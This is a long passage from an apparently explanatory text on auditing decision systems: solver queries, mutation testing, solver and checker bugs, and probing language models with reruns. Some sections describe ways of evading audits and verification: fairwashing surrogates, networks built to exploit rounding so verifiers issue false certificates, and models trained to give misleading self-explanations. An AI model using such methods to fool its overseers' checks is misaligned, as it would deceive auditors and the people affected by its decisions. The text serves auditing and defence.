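The list misses three of the five faults. Asking whether the bank approves everyone with at least five years of employment, an income of at least 24 thousand and a ratio of at most 60% would catch the wrong cap and the extra year. Asking whether it can approve anyone with less than five years of employment and a ratio above 40% would catch the third.

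With these additions, the list catches all five faults, but that score depends on which faults the investigator thought to plant. A version that lowers the second route's minimum income from 24 to 23 thousand would pass all five questions. A program can generate such variants by changing each number and comparison in the rule.

Some planted faults have no effect. For example, adding a 60% cap to the first route changes nothing because that route already has a 40% limit, so no question could detect the fault. A solver can identify these cases by searching for an applicant whom the original and changed versions treat differently. If it finds one, that applicant may also help identify the missing question.

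Even a fault that changes decisions may be irrelevant to a particular norm. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) counts a fault as relevant only if it could break the property under test. Lowering the cap to 50% makes the bank stricter, so this fault can't break the norm against lending above 60%. It matters only if the bank has promised loans to people with ratios up to 60%.

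Planted faults can expose weaknesses in formal proofs too. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that plants them in programs written in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code. In one example, deleting an "if" block makes a program always return an empty list, but the program still satisfies its specification. The paper also cites a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified systems, some caused by wrong or incomplete specifications.

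Planting faults also tests the tool that answers the questions. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes running the prover on many faulty versions of the verified program, out of concern that the specification and the program that checked the proof might both have bugs. The prover did not prove any of the faulty versions correct.

General questions may need specific examples alongside them. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a comparison across 40 Python projects of unit tests, which give the expected result for particular inputs, and property tests, which check a general statement on many generated inputs. Of the 1,610 planted faults that the tests detected, unit tests caught 1,365 and property tests caught 467, including the 245 that unit tests missed. Some of the difference may come from how many tests of each kind the projects had. Two specific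 cases would be useful additions to the bank's list. The bank should approve someone with an income of 24 thousand, a ratio of 60% and five years of employment, but refuse the same person with an income of 23 thousand.

### Fixed lists and adaptive questions

With a fixed list, a bank can rerun the same questions whenever it changes its rule and compare the answers. But anyone who knows the list can prepare for it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta monitored those searches and repeatedly ran them itself to delete the advertisements they turned up, without checking all its advertisements systematically.

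A company that knows an auditor's questions in advance may need to falsify very few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. They propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which ones the auditor will use. The company must then falsify many more answers, so the auditor can more easily catch it by including questions whose true answers the auditor already knows.

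Adaptive questioning is harder to prepare for, and it lets an investigator follow up on a suspicious answer. But the 3/n bound doesn't apply to it. If an expert asks 100 questions and bases each on earlier answers, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial. A second trial would require someone to start again independently, and the result would be meaningful only if the expert usually finds the faults in systems known to be faulty.

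The problem with counting trials doesn't arise for exhaustive answers from a readable model. If a solver proves that the bank can't approve anyone with a ratio above 60%, the result holds no matter how the investigator chose the question. A bank that knows the question in advance also can't pass by correcting a few selected applicants, because the query covers all of them. But it could still neglect the norms it expects nobody to ask about. An investigator can therefore rerun a published list of questions after every change, keep some questions private, and add to the list whenever adaptive questioning finds a new fault.

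## Checking that the answers hold for the system in use

A solver's proof that the bank can't lend to anyone with a debt ratio above 60% applies to the model, which may differ from the program the bank runs on real applicants. An answer can also mislead because the solver made a mistake, a what-if case could never happen, or the bank chose which model to show.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
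|---|---|---|
| The model differs from the system | The two decide the same case differently | Query the code as it runs, and compare model and system on fresh cases |
| The solver makes a mistake | A returned case fails when someone runs it, or two solvers disagree | Replay the case, or demand a proof that another program can check |
| A what-if answer doesn't carry over | The case has absurd values, or a small further change reverses the result | Add the missing facts, and ask about a range of cases |
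| The company picks a flattering model | The model's errors all favour the company's account | Compare group by group, on cases the company didn't choose |
| The system has changed | The version in use is not the one that the investigator checked | Tie each answer to a version, and query again |

### A correct decision tree in a faulty program

Judson and colleagues tried their method on a small program that sorts people into high and low risk of diabetes. The program calculates each person's body-mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height, and passes it to a decision tree. The tree is correct, but it requires a BMI in kilograms per square metre. The program receives weights in pounds and heights in inches and never converts them, so it classes a high-risk person as low-risk.

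Someone who weighs 220 pounds and is 66 inches tall has a BMI of 35.5, but the program calculates 220/66², or about 0.05. Suppose the tree counts a BMI of 30 or more as high-risk. An investigator who queries only the tree will find that it classes such people correctly, even though the program misclassifies them.

Judson and colleagues queried the whole program, including the code that calculates the BMI. They asked whether a different weight would have led to a high-risk result, and the answer was yes. With a BMI cut-off of 30, someone 66 inches tall would have to weigh at least 130,680 pounds, or about 59 tonnes. That weight is therefore a better clue that something is wrong than the "yes" is. An investigator who allows only weights up to 1,000 pounds would get a "no", which is just as suspicious, because body weight should affect the risk of diabetes.

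Even a query on the full code can miss this fault. The code doesn't record the units of its inputs, so an investigator who describes a person in kilograms and metres will get the right BMI and the right result. The scenario has to use the numbers the system actually receives, and the log of a real decision is a good place to find them.

The bank could overlook a similar mistake. If its branches sent monthly incomes to a rule written for yearly ones, the program would refuse almost everyone, so hardly any test of a norm against lending would reveal a breach.

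### What 98% agreement leaves open

When nobody can read a system's program, the investigator has to query a surrogate model fitted to the system's decisions. People often report a surrogate's fidelity as the share of cases on which it agrees with the system, but this average can be high even if the two often disagree on rare cases.

Suppose the bank still runs its original program, with no debt cap on the second route, and won't let outsiders read it. An analyst fits a surrogate to past decisions, and it happens to match the repaired rule exactly. The surrogate and the program then differ only on applicants with debt ratios above 60% who qualify by the second route. If these are 2% of applicants, the surrogate matches the program 98% of the time. A solver can prove that the surrogate never approves anyone with a debt ratio above 60%, but the bank lends to everyone in that 2%.

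Suppose the surrogate and the system disagree on a share δ of all cases, and the norm concerns a share s of all cases. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall within the norm's cases, and the two agree on only 1 − δ/s of those cases, or on none if s is no larger than δ.

| Share of cases the norm concerns | Lowest possible agreement on them, given 98% overall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 80% |
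| 5% | 60% |
| 2% or less | 0% |

The worst case is not far-fetched. Fitting methods usually minimise the average error, so they have little reason to get a small group right.

The investigator can instead measure agreement on fresh cases from the norm's scenario. If the program and the surrogate agree on 300 random applicants with ratios above 60%, their disagreement rate in that group is about 1% or less, by the rule of three. But the surrogate refuses everyone above 60%, so the program refused all 300 too, and the investigator could have learned as much by testing the program alone.

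A surrogate is more useful for finding breaches. If a query on it returns a case that breaks the norm, the investigator can run the program on that case. If the program breaks the norm too, the breach is real, even if the surrogate is inaccurate on other cases.

*BlockCert* (2025) describes surrogates for parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Each surrogate comes with a certificate that records how closely it matches the original on a stated data set. A small program can recheck the certificate from the published files, which guards against a false or mistaken fidelity figure. The certificate doesn't establish how closely the surrogate matches the original on other data.

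For some neural networks, a simplified model can support a full proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) requires one proof that the norm holds for the simplified network and another that the simplified network allows for everything the original can do. Together they prove that the norm holds for the original. A fitted surrogate has no equivalent of the second proof.

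### A readable network in front of a language model

Fitting a readable surrogate to a whole large language model is hardly practical. Manuele Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* suggests leaving the language model unreadable but not letting it make the decision. The language model would read an applicant's documents and propose facts, and a Bayesian network would draw the conclusion. A Bayesian network is a diagram of facts, with arrows between those that depend on each other and probabilities that measure how strongly. Experts would draw up the network in advance, so an investigator could read and query it. Nobody has built this system yet.

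In Leonelli's example, a person applies for benefits, and eligibility depends on employment, income, residency and past contributions. The language model reports with high confidence that the applicant is unemployed, but it also finds weak signs of a regular income. The network flags this combination as unlikely and prompts the language model to recheck the bank statements and employer references. On the second reading, the language model finds no income, and the network puts the probability of eligibility at 0.87. An applicant who disagrees can challenge a particular fact, such as the contribution record.

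The network would treat the language model's reports as evidence and not as settled facts. To take some invented figures, suppose half of all applicants are unemployed, and 10% of unemployed people and 95% of employed people have a regular income. Bank statements show that this applicant has one. The language model says the applicant is unemployed, and it is nine times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. The odds of unemployment are then

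1 × (0.10 / 0.95) × 9 ≈ 0.95

or a probability of about 49%. If the network had accepted the report as a fact, it would have treated unemployment as certain. The weak point is the nine. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody knows how to derive such a number properly from a language model's output.

His main warning is that a sound network can reach wrong conclusions because the language model gives it wrong inputs. The language model may miss the relevant phrases so consistently that a condition looks *more* likely when the text contains no sign of it. Examining or querying the network won't reveal this error. An investigator would have to give the language model documents whose facts people have already established and compare its reports with those facts.

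The second reading can also go wrong, because it ends when the facts fit together, even if they aren't true. If the applicant in the example did have some freelance income, the reading that cleared the flag was wrong. Leonelli says there is no theory yet of when the facts are consistent enough to proceed.

The network can also be wrong about the law. If a program learns the network from past decisions, the network may match the statute in most cases but depart from it in unusual ones, where past officials made mistakes. Its reasoning would then be coherent but wrong, and Leonelli fears that officials may trust it more than a bare answer from a language model because it looks so orderly.

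### When the solver is wrong

Solvers are large programs, and they have bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports a formula, mixing whole-number arithmetic with a cosine, that Z3 wrongly classified as satisfiable. Substituting the values Z3 returned into the formula would have shown that they didn't satisfy it. The developers soon fixed the bug.

When a solver wrongly answers "no", it gives no example that can be tried on the system. Philipp (2026) found several such errors in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. In one, the solver Z3 had to find a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} fits, but Z3 answered that no such set exists. Another solver, clasp, reported that a problem with two solutions had none, and in a related problem it reported a solution as the best when a better one existed.

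Such bugs can last for years. *Once4All* (2025) found 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, another widely used solver, and three of those in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. Most of the 43 made the solver crash rather than give a wrong answer, but four were soundness bugs, which can produce wrong answers.

People found these bugs by searching for them, often in rarely used features. The loan queries only compare whole numbers, and none of the Z3 defects that Philipp describes would affect them. Philipp also checked all 3,726 answers that Z3 gave during the verification of 20 software packages, and all were correct. For a simple rule, a mistake in the model is probably a much greater risk than a mistake by the solver.

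Tools for neural networks have a shorter record. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on networks with counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. It revealed bugs in three well-established tools, including α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every question has a counterexample, so a tool that claims to have proved a property probably has a bug. The 2026 competition also included 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

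### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can support a "no" with a written proof that a much simpler program can check. The proof is short for the repaired loan rule and the norm against lending above 60%.

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r > 60 | The scenario |
| 2 | The applicant qualifies by the first or the second route | The bank approves the loan |
| 3 | The first route requires r ≤ 40 | The rule |
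| 4 | The second route requires r ≤ 60 | The rule |
| 5 | The applicant doesn't qualify by the first route | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 6 | The applicant doesn't qualify by the second route | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 2, 5 and 6 |

Each step lists the earlier lines it uses, so the checker never has to search. It can confirm line 5 by adding the inequalities r > 60 and 40 ≥ r. The sum is r + 40 > r + 60, which is false for every r. In harder cases the proof must also include the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them.

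Proofs about neural networks combine many such sums. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof as a tree that follows how the verifier split the problem into cases. At each leaf, a list of multipliers shows that the remaining inequalities contradict each other. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them, which helps keep each leaf small.

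The whole proof can still be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* notes that proofs take up a lot of memory and that a verifier must switch off some of its speed-ups while producing one. An investigator may therefore get a proof for a smaller network but only a "no" without a proof for a larger one.

Checkers can be faulty too, and Philipp found defects in three of them. One accepts a "proof" with no reasoning in it, and another reads the number −010 as −8, because some programming languages use a leading zero to mark numbers in base eight. He therefore had AI agents write checkers together with proofs that the checkers are correct, and separate software checked those proofs. For most kinds of proof he has two such checkers, so a false proof would have to pass both.

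A valid proof can also be about the wrong problem. Investigators often put several queries in one file, with commands that discard the assumptions of one query before the next begins. Philipp found that a new solver called Sundance ignores these commands and combines all the assumptions. Suppose the first query concerns applicants with ratios above 60% and the second concerns those with ratios up to 60%. The combined assumptions contradict each other, so the solver can "prove" anything from them. Philipp's checker accepted a proof of this kind because the reasoning was correct for the problem as Sundance had read it. The checker therefore has to read the investigator's original file independently and confirm that the proof is about the problem in that file.

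### Rounding

Most solvers and many verifiers use exact numbers, while programs usually use floating-point arithmetic, which stores fractions to a limited precision and rounds after each step. Suppose the bank's program stores the 60% cap as 0.6 and adds up the share of income that each of an applicant's debts takes. In the usual format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to slightly more than 0.6, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6. If an applicant on the second route has debts that take 10%, 20% and 30% of their income, the program refuses the loan when it adds the debts in that order and approves it when it adds them in reverse. An exact model approves the loan either way. The bank could avoid the problem by calculating in whole cents.

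A neural network may add up millions of numbers, so rounding has more chances to affect the result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to attack verifiers that check whether small changes to an image can alter a network's decision. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, certified the network as safe from such changes on 32 test images and on altered versions of all of them. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did so for 29 of the originals and none of the altered versions, because it is conservative enough to leave some room for rounding. But CROWN can still be wrong about a specially built network. That network's decision depends on whether one neuron exceeds 0.0000001, and CROWN proves that the neuron always stays at zero, which is true only in exact arithmetic.

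In 2021, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* showed that someone could design a network to exploit rounding errors, so that its real robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that seemed well protected. Its developers had formally verified it, and it computes with exact fractions. It uses the margin m, the gap between the network's score for the class it chose and its score for a rival class. If the margin can change by at most L for each unit of change in the image, then no change of size up to ε can reverse the decision as long as

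m > L × ε

For three ordinary networks, Murray found no test image with a false certificate at the usual values of ε. He then altered a network that recognises handwritten digits by adding a million to the output of every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the huge numbers leave rounding errors when they cancel. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the altered network put in a different class. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, and the search may have missed some.

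This problem is unlikely to arise by accident, but a dishonest developer could create it with little effect on the network's accuracy. Murray's solution is to require a margin large enough to also cover the largest possible rounding error. The new certifier rejects every certificate he had shown to be false, and on most networks it approves nearly as many images as before. He proved the underlying theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it has not been verified.

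Rounding also complicates the replay of counterexamples. The neural network competition used to accept counterexamples that slightly overstepped the limits on the input, so two tools could both be right, one with a proof and the other with a counterexample just outside the limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026 the input has had to respect the limits exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the forbidden result by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that a case very close to the boundary might still come out differently on another computer. A replay should therefore use the same software and hardware as the system in use.

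### What-if answers that don't carry over

A what-if answer can be correct for the exact case and still give bad advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. A lender refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with $14,000 in the bank. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save the extra money for two years. Her plan assumes, without the lender having told her so, that the decision is monotonic, meaning that having more than $14,000 won't hurt. It also assumes stability, meaning that the advice will still work when she is 34 and earns $55,000. She may also expect the advice to work for people like her.

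Günther and colleagues prove that a what-if answer with no region of stability around either the altered case or the original one gives no information about how a continuous decision function treats other cases. The function could approve the altered case and do anything elsewhere. In one of their illustrations, a random forest predicts a high income for someone who works a certain number of hours, but not for someone who works longer.

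They propose that lenders attach an "explanation card" that states where the advice holds. For a decision tree, a program can work this out from the tip that the altered case reaches, because everyone who meets the conditions on the way to that tip gets the same decision. One card, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 marks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't also open a checking account. Another card suggests a master's degree and a 32-hour week to someone predicted to have a low income, but states that the advice may fail if they study beyond the master's.

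We can write a card for Ana's option of one more year of continuous employment. The advice holds as long as she earns at least 24 thousand and her debt ratio is at most 60%. It also works for every applicant with four years of employment, an income from 24 to 29 thousand and a ratio of at most 60%. That covers 366 possible applicants, counting in whole thousands and whole percentages. Her other option, raising her income to 30 thousand, is more fragile. If her debt ratio also rose from 35% to 41%, the bank would refuse her again, unless she had reached five years of employment by then.

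An investigator with a solver can check such a card with a necessity query that covers the whole region. The size of the region also matters. Under Günther and colleagues' definition, a counterfactual counts as stable even if its region is tiny, but they agree that most people would consider such advice useless.

Other what-if cases fail because they couldn't occur. Suppose the bank's form also records age, and a query returns a 20-year-old with 40 years of continuous employment. The investigator can add the condition that years of employment are at most age minus 15, and run the query again. This isn't necessary if the solver reports that no case breaks the norm, because that result covers possible applicants as well as impossible ones.

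The program receives files, and errors can give a file values that no real person could have. A clerk who leaves out a decimal point can turn a debt ratio of 35.0% into 350%. If an investigator excludes every ratio above 100% as impossible, no query will show what the bank does with that file. It is safer to run the query with and without such exclusions and examine the cases that appear only without them.

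### Models chosen to pass

The mistakes discussed so far have mostly been unintentional. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues drew attention to a deliberate deception called "fairwashing", in which a company justifies an unfair black box with a readable surrogate that looks fair. They showed that a program can search through many rule lists and pick one that imitates the black box closely but discriminates less.

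The bank could do this with its treatment of parental leave. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, it refuses ten who would have got a loan if it had counted their leave as employment. The bank publishes a surrogate that counts leave as employment but otherwise matches its program. The surrogate has a fidelity of 99%, and a query on it finds no breach of the norm on leave, at least if leave affects only the years of employment.

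The disagreements reveal that the bank treats people who took leave differently. In all ten, the surrogate approves an applicant who took leave and whom the bank refused. If only 10% of applicants took leave and the errors fell at random, the chance that all ten would land in that group is one in ten billion. An investigator can look for such a pattern by comparing the surrogate with real decisions separately for each group that a norm protects. The bank must not choose which cases are compared, because it could leave these ten out.

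What-if explanations can be manipulated too. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a developer can train a model whose counterfactual explanations look equally hard for two groups to satisfy, but become much easier for one group after a slight change to the input. An auditor who tests only the original loan applications sees equal treatment, while people in that group who know about the change have an easier way to get a loan.

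Regions of stability are a partial defence, because an explanation that changes completely after a slight change to the input is stable over hardly any region. But the lender normally produces the explanation card, so someone else has to check it. An investigator with a readable program can ask, without having to guess the secret change, whether any two nearly identical applicants would get very different advice. They can also query the code directly instead of relying on the company's surrogate. Without access to the code, the best protection is to keep some test cases private, as in the audits that Godinot and colleagues propose.

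### Keeping the answers up to date

An answer about last month's program may not apply to this month's. The usual way to identify a version is by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The investigator can store the hash with each answer, and anybody can later compare it with the hash of the program in use. The hash has to cover the settings as well as the code, because if the bank keeps its 60% cap in a separate file, an employee could raise it to 80% without changing the program.

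A company can also enforce the check automatically. Philipp set up his software so that nobody can change a checker in the main version unless a report shows that every query passed for exactly that change. This resembles proof-carrying code, an older method that *BlockCert* cites as its inspiration. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. The bank could likewise set its computers to block a new lending rule until its proofs have passed.

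Philipp also requires a list of everything the proofs rely on but don't cover. For the bank, the list would include the software that reads application forms and the credit agency that supplies debt ratios. Hashes don't detect changes in either of these. If the agency starts to count student loans, the bank's decisions will change even though its program and settings stay the same. The model may still match the program exactly, but the debt ratio will no longer have the meaning intended in the norm. The bank therefore needs to query the model again, and perhaps rewrite the norm, whenever something on the list changes.

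An investigator can replay a counterexample on the live program, using a test account so that nobody gets a real loan. If the program breaks the norm as predicted, the breach is real. If it refuses the applicant, either the solver or the model is wrong, and the investigator can tell which by working through the rule by hand for that case. If the form won't accept the values, the investigator needs to add the form's limits to the model. After correcting any mistake in the model, the investigator has to run all the queries again, because the norms that seemed to hold were checked on the uncorrected model.

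Between changes, the bank can run the model alongside the program and compare their decisions on every real application. This takes little computation, since the model only has to evaluate a short rule. A mismatch casts doubt on every "no" answer from the model until someone finds the cause. It doesn't affect breaches that an investigator has already replayed on the live program, because those don't depend on the model.

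## Putting what-if questions to language models

A large language model calculates its answers from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules, so it isn't a glass box. It is also far too large for the tools that verify neural networks. Suppose the bank replaces its lending program with a language model. The prompt, the text the model receives, contains the lending rule and an applicant's letter, and asks for a decision. An investigator can still put what-if questions to this system in three ways.

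| Practice | What the investigator does | What the answers can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Changes the prompt, runs the model many times and compares the decisions | Whether that change affected the decision in that case | Every case that nobody ran |
| Ask | Asks the model what it would do, then compares its answer with reruns | A prediction worth testing | Whether the prediction is true, until someone tests it |
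| Query a readable layer | Writes the rules in logic and questions them with a solver | What the rules allow in every case | Whether the logic matches the written policy, and whether the language model obeys it |

With all three, the investigator must first decide what the question changes. To rerun Ana's application without her parental leave, they must rewrite her letter so that it mentions six years of continuous employment. If they only delete the sentence about the leave, the model's input will still include the statement that she has worked for four years, and they will have answered an altered-input query instead of a causal one.

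### Changing the rule in the prompt

An investigator may first want to know whether the model uses a rule it is given at all. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this on five language models with up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas, such as data protection, finance and online platform policies. Each prompt gave a rule and a case and asked whether the case complied. They then kept the case but deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not".

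| Model | Verdicts changed: rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule reversed | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

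The researchers adapted Llama Guard, a safety filter, to a task its developers hadn't trained it for. It answered "compliant" almost every time, so we can infer little about the other four models from its figures.

Those four were nearly as accurate without the rule as with it. They could apparently judge most cases from the description alone, perhaps because they had learned the relevant law in training. So a verdict that stays the same when the rule is deleted may be correct, but it gives no evidence that the model would follow a rule it hadn't seen before.

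Low percentages also don't prove that a model ignores its rule. If the bank lowered the cap on its second route from 60% to 50%, a program that followed the rule perfectly would change its decision for only 63,720 of the 832,341 possible applicants, or 7.7%.

The results for the swapped rules are harder to explain away. A case that breaks a privacy law usually doesn't break a rule about electronic payments, so a model that applied the new rule would probably withdraw many of its "non-compliant" verdicts. But Sadhu and colleagues didn't work out the correct verdict under each altered rule. Their prompts also cut every rule off after 300 characters, so in some cases the models may not have received the relevant clause.

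Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at cases where deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Each of the four general-purpose models had 94 to 187 such cases. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts in these cases, which they take as a sign that models do track the rule when it matters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 67% to 72% would have changed anyway if the new verdicts had been unrelated to the old ones, and only one model clearly exceeded the rate expected for it. Selecting cases where the verdict had already changed once also favours those where a model's verdicts are simply unstable.

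Telling the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy on the cases where verdicts never changed, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The material mattered more than this instruction. On a set of contract questions, Llama-3.3-70B changed 32% of its verdicts, about four times its rate on the main data.

An investigator who has the rule in logic can choose better cases. A solver can search for an applicant whom the 60% cap and the 50% cap treat differently, and could return

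i = 24, r = 51, e = 5

The bank should approve this applicant under the old cap and refuse them under the new one. If the language model gives the same decision with either cap in the prompt, it isn't applying the cap to this applicant.

### Asking the model what it would do

Rerunning a prompt takes time, and an investigator may not know which change to try. It would help if the model could explain its own decisions, or if a tool could read an explanation from its internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge such explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model would do with a different prompt.

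In one of their examples, a user asked the model Gemma 3 to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

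An automated process found thousands of such cases. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour and tries 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause. A judge then reviews the experiments. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

The researchers then used the measured results as a test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change, and estimated the probability that the change would alter how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It could also consult one of three interpretability tools, which try to show what a model is computing internally:

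- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into labelled features

None of the tools helped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder. The autoencoder's output often mentioned both the feature that the researchers had changed and the behaviour in question, but it stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 changes that affected behaviour.

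Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviour with a clear cause that changing the prompt could reveal, so tools might do better or worse on other questions. They also barred tools that intervene in the model, because using them would come close to running the experiment.

Asking the model itself worked badly without special training. In one test, a user described a moral dilemma, gave an opinion and asked for the model's view. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B always said yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no.

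Training on tens of thousands of measured outcomes improved the smaller model a lot. It identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. The larger model still identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. Neither model's training included questions of this type, so the smaller model's improvement shows that the skill can carry over to them.

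The improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B. Another paper did find an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test, and the researchers can't explain the difference. For now, an investigator should treat a model's statement that it "would have approved Ana without the leave" like a forecast from an informed outsider, and use it to decide which prompt to run next.

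### Recovering a rule the model won't explain

The bank's language model might have learned a lending rule in training rather than being given one in the prompt. If an investigator could reconstruct that rule, they could query it like any other glass-box model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how well current methods can reconstruct such rules.

One experiment used 720 copies of a small language model, each trained to follow a different hidden decision tree. The input had ten named fields, and each tree used one to four of them. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Others learned to give confident explanations that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI agent saw ten randomly chosen decisions and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. A second agent applied that rule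 to 90 further inputs.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient-based tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Each figure is the share of decisions that the recovered rules predicted correctly. A truthful explanation helped more than any tool, but an investigator can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is truthful. The gradient-based tools helped in all three situations. They estimate how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each field, which is close to answering a what-if question. Most of the other tools mainly detected which fields were present in the input, whether or not the tree used them. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test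 gradient-based tools, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

None of the methods recovered rules accurately enough to verify anything. For trees with three fields, the number of inputs in the bank's rule, and models without explanations, the best tool's rules predicted 71% of decisions correctly. With four fields they predicted only 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A solver could prove that such a three-field rule never approves anyone above 60%, but the rule would be a surrogate that matches the model on 71% of decisions.

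Zhong and colleagues let an AI research agent try to improve the method for about 25 hours. It tested 78 variants and gained one or two percentage points. Choosing the ten inputs deliberately might help more, since random ones often miss the informative branches of a tree. But real models are larger, and their inputs don't come as ten labelled fields.

### Why reruns can't establish "always"

A solver can prove that the loan rule never gives an applicant in a scenario a forbidden result, but no number of reruns can prove the same about a language model.

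One reason is that a language model usually picks each word at random from several likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. If it refuses Ana once and then approves her once with the leave removed, the difference may be chance, so the investigator has to compare how often it approves each version. With 30 runs of each and a true approval rate near 50%, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted a change as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective only if it moved it by at most 15, and set aside everything in between. A five-point bias against people who took leave would be too small to detect in an experiment of that size, although it could affect many applicants.

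Norms that forbid a result have the same problem. If the model never breaks the norm in 30 runs on one application, the 3/n bound still allows a breach in about 10% of runs.

Developers can set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely word. This makes the output steadier but not fully repeatable. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) ran the same extraction three times on 234 sentences with a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed. The number of exact matches with the reference answers differed by up to two between runs because the hardware processes many requests in parallel.

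Another difficulty is that a model's answer can depend on wording. The bank's old program received three numbers, but its language model receives a letter, and people can describe the same income, debts and career in countless ways. Gemma's mistake depended on the names of two parameters. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", but kept it a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted". When an agent made the same described changes again in its own words, about a tenth of the measured effects did not recur. A result from one wording of Ana's letter therefore may not hold for another. Nobody has a formula for "every letter that states these facts", so a solver can't search them all.

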